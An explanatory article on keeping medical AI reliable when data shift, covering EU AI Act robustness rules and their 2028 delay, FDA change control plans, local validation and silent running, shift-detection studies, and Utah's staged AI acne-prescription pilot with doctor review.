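The European Union's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, to be robust. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life and declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup plans are one way to comply.

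The article usefully separates adversarial examples, which it places under cybersecurity, from ordinary faults, since success against one gives little assurance about the other. But it sets no threshold that a system must meet, and its wording fits some clinical changes better than others. A pain score on the wrong scale is plainly an inconsistency, while an older group of patients is not an error or a fault, although it can make a model just as inaccurate. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

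The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to take effect by August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

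Until then, manufacturers must still comply with the EU's separate law on medical devices. The industry body MedTech Europe explains that the European Parliament wanted to build the AI requirements into such product laws, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. Machinery did get its own arrangement, and Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm whose clients include companies that have to comply, calls the different treatment of medical devices unfortunate.

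Devices already on the market by August 2028 will come under the new duty only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This could discourage manufacturers from redesigning fragile networks to cope with new scanners, since doing so might bring their devices under the new requirements. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant design change.

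Article 15 doesn't yet apply to medical devices, so it can hardly explain why hospitals have been slow to adopt them, except where companies have delayed products to prepare for it.

### Updates and monitoring under American rules

A model trained on data from one make of scanner may need retraining when a hospital buys another. Under American rules, a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application, so a company might put off a useful update. To avoid this, the FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test the new version and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

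IntuitionLabs, a software company, describes the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 on these plans as a shift towards overseeing devices throughout their use. For example, a plan could allow a company to add images from new mammography machines to its training data, as long as the updated network reaches a stated sensitivity on each make of machine. A plan would help less with a change that nobody had predicted.

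The FDA's rules for measuring how well AI devices perform once they are in use are less settled. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how companies and hospitals should measure performance and detect declines, but this request doesn't require anyone to monitor devices. The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries from manufacturers and others. These reports depend on someone noticing that a device has failed, which is unlikely if a software update lowers every mammogram's score slightly.

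Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of authorisation. Recalls can have many causes, so the 6% figure does not measure how often devices fail because of distribution shift.

### Why one external validation is not enough

Manufacturers have no general duty to prove that a device works at each hospital, so much of the testing falls to the buyers. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, who worked on the count of trials, called clearance "the beginning of due diligence" in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He suggests that buyers ask vendors for the registration number and main outcome of any trial, and ask whether its patients resembled their own and who was excluded. The last question matters because the trials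 often left out pregnant women and almost always left out children.

A good trial at another hospital would still not settle whether a model will work at the buyer's own. The first Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so a buyer who had read only the best result would have been badly misled. A result can also go out of date at the hospital where the model was tested.

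In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test at regular intervals for as long as it uses the model. External validation aims to show that a model will work in general, but a hospital only needs to know whether it works on its own patients now.

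Replacing external validation with local testing probably goes too far. External validation can expose a shortcut before dozens of hospitals spend money on testing the model themselves, and a developer who has tested at ten varied hospitals has given the eleventh some reason for confidence. Small hospitals may also have too few cases for a local test to be informative. For example, if a model's sensitivity is 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 61 patients with the disease. If 2% of a hospital's patients have the disease, it would need to follow about 3,100 patients, or about 12,300 to measure sensitivity to within 5 points.

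A small hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, though pooling can hide a fault that affects only one of them. It could also run simpler checks that need fewer patients, such as whether units and file formats are correct and whether the model flags a plausible share of patients.

### Silent running

The first local test usually uses stored records. The next step is silent running, in which the model makes predictions from live data but nobody acts on them. Staff then compare the recorded predictions with what happened to the patients.

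Running a model silently on live data can reveal faults that don't show up in stored records. A laboratory result might arrive an hour after its timestamp, or the live system might send images in a format that was absent from the training data, as happened with the kidney network. The hospital can also choose an alert threshold from its own results instead of copying another hospital's.

The method has an ethical drawback if the model turns out to be good, because nobody will have read its correct warnings about patients. Finding out how staff respond to the alerts still requires a trial on the wards.

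A causal graph can help staff decide which changes should trigger a new test, though none of this requires a causal model. For example, the graph would show that a scanner software update can affect a network's input even though the patients are the same, so the hospital should repeat the test after the update instead of waiting for the next annual review.

### How well monitoring detects a harmful change

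Between full tests, software can monitor the data for changes, but it is hard to detect the changes that matter without constantly raising alarms about those that don't. If a hospital checks each of 20 columns of data every month, using a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, it should expect one false alarm a month on average even if nothing has changed.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared several detectors in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease, using 130,486 retinal photographs, and then simulated changes in image quality and in the mix of patients by sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. The network's sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups, so a clinic whose patients came mostly from the group with the lowest sensitivity would miss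 many more cases than the average suggested.

The most successful method trains a second network to tell recent images from the original ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the data have changed. With 1,000 images, this method always detected the simulated changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses. It was also the only method to detect a change in the balance of men and women, but needed more than 30,000 images to do so. A busy screening programme might collect that many in a few months, whereas a small clinic might never reach that number.

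The study shows that detection can work when researchers create a clear change and know where to look. A real change may be more gradual or affect only one machine. The detector also doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. A new logo in the corner of every photograph would be easy to detect, even if it didn't affect the network's grades.

The Toronto detector that Subasri and colleagues tested avoids some of these false alarms by monitoring the model's outputs, so it responded to the harmful changes in testing habits but not to the new troponin test. The researchers also used alarms to trigger retraining, which improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But outputs can shift because more patients are ill, and a model can become less accurate while the distribution of its outputs stays the same, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to collect outcomes and look for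 the cause.

### Acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah is trying a different approach, in which doctors' supervision loosens as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot that lets its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. The pilot covers only mild and moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

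ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

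Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The first stage should catch a clearly poor system. If doctors would agree with 90% of a system's prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. At a true rate of 93%, it would pass about 29% of the time. The safety target is weaker evidence, because even a system that caused serious adverse events in 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of causing none in the first 100. Serious harm from acne creams should be much rarer than that, so the requirement mainly protects against a system that causes far more harm than expected.

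Doctors can also agree with the AI when both are wrong. If they judge from the same photographs, poor lighting could mislead both in the same way. Doctors who see a proposed prescription may be more likely to accept it than they would have been to choose it themselves.

Distribution shift is most likely to cause trouble in the third stage, because new phones will take different pictures and advertising may attract patients unlike the first few hundred. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes one in 200 of them wrong. The doctors' monthly sample would contain one of these errors every two months on average, although reviewing every side effect should reveal some others. The app also scores the severity of a patient's acne. If it uses this score to decide whom to refer, a phone camera that hides inflammation could weaken the referral safeguard as well as the diagnosis.

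Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months but does not endorse the technology. Nolla Health must have a plan to monitor risks, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) opposed an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. The board objected that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient for side effects, drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. It also complained that nobody had consulted it before the pilot went ahead. Both objections would apply even if the model were perfectly robust to changed inputs.
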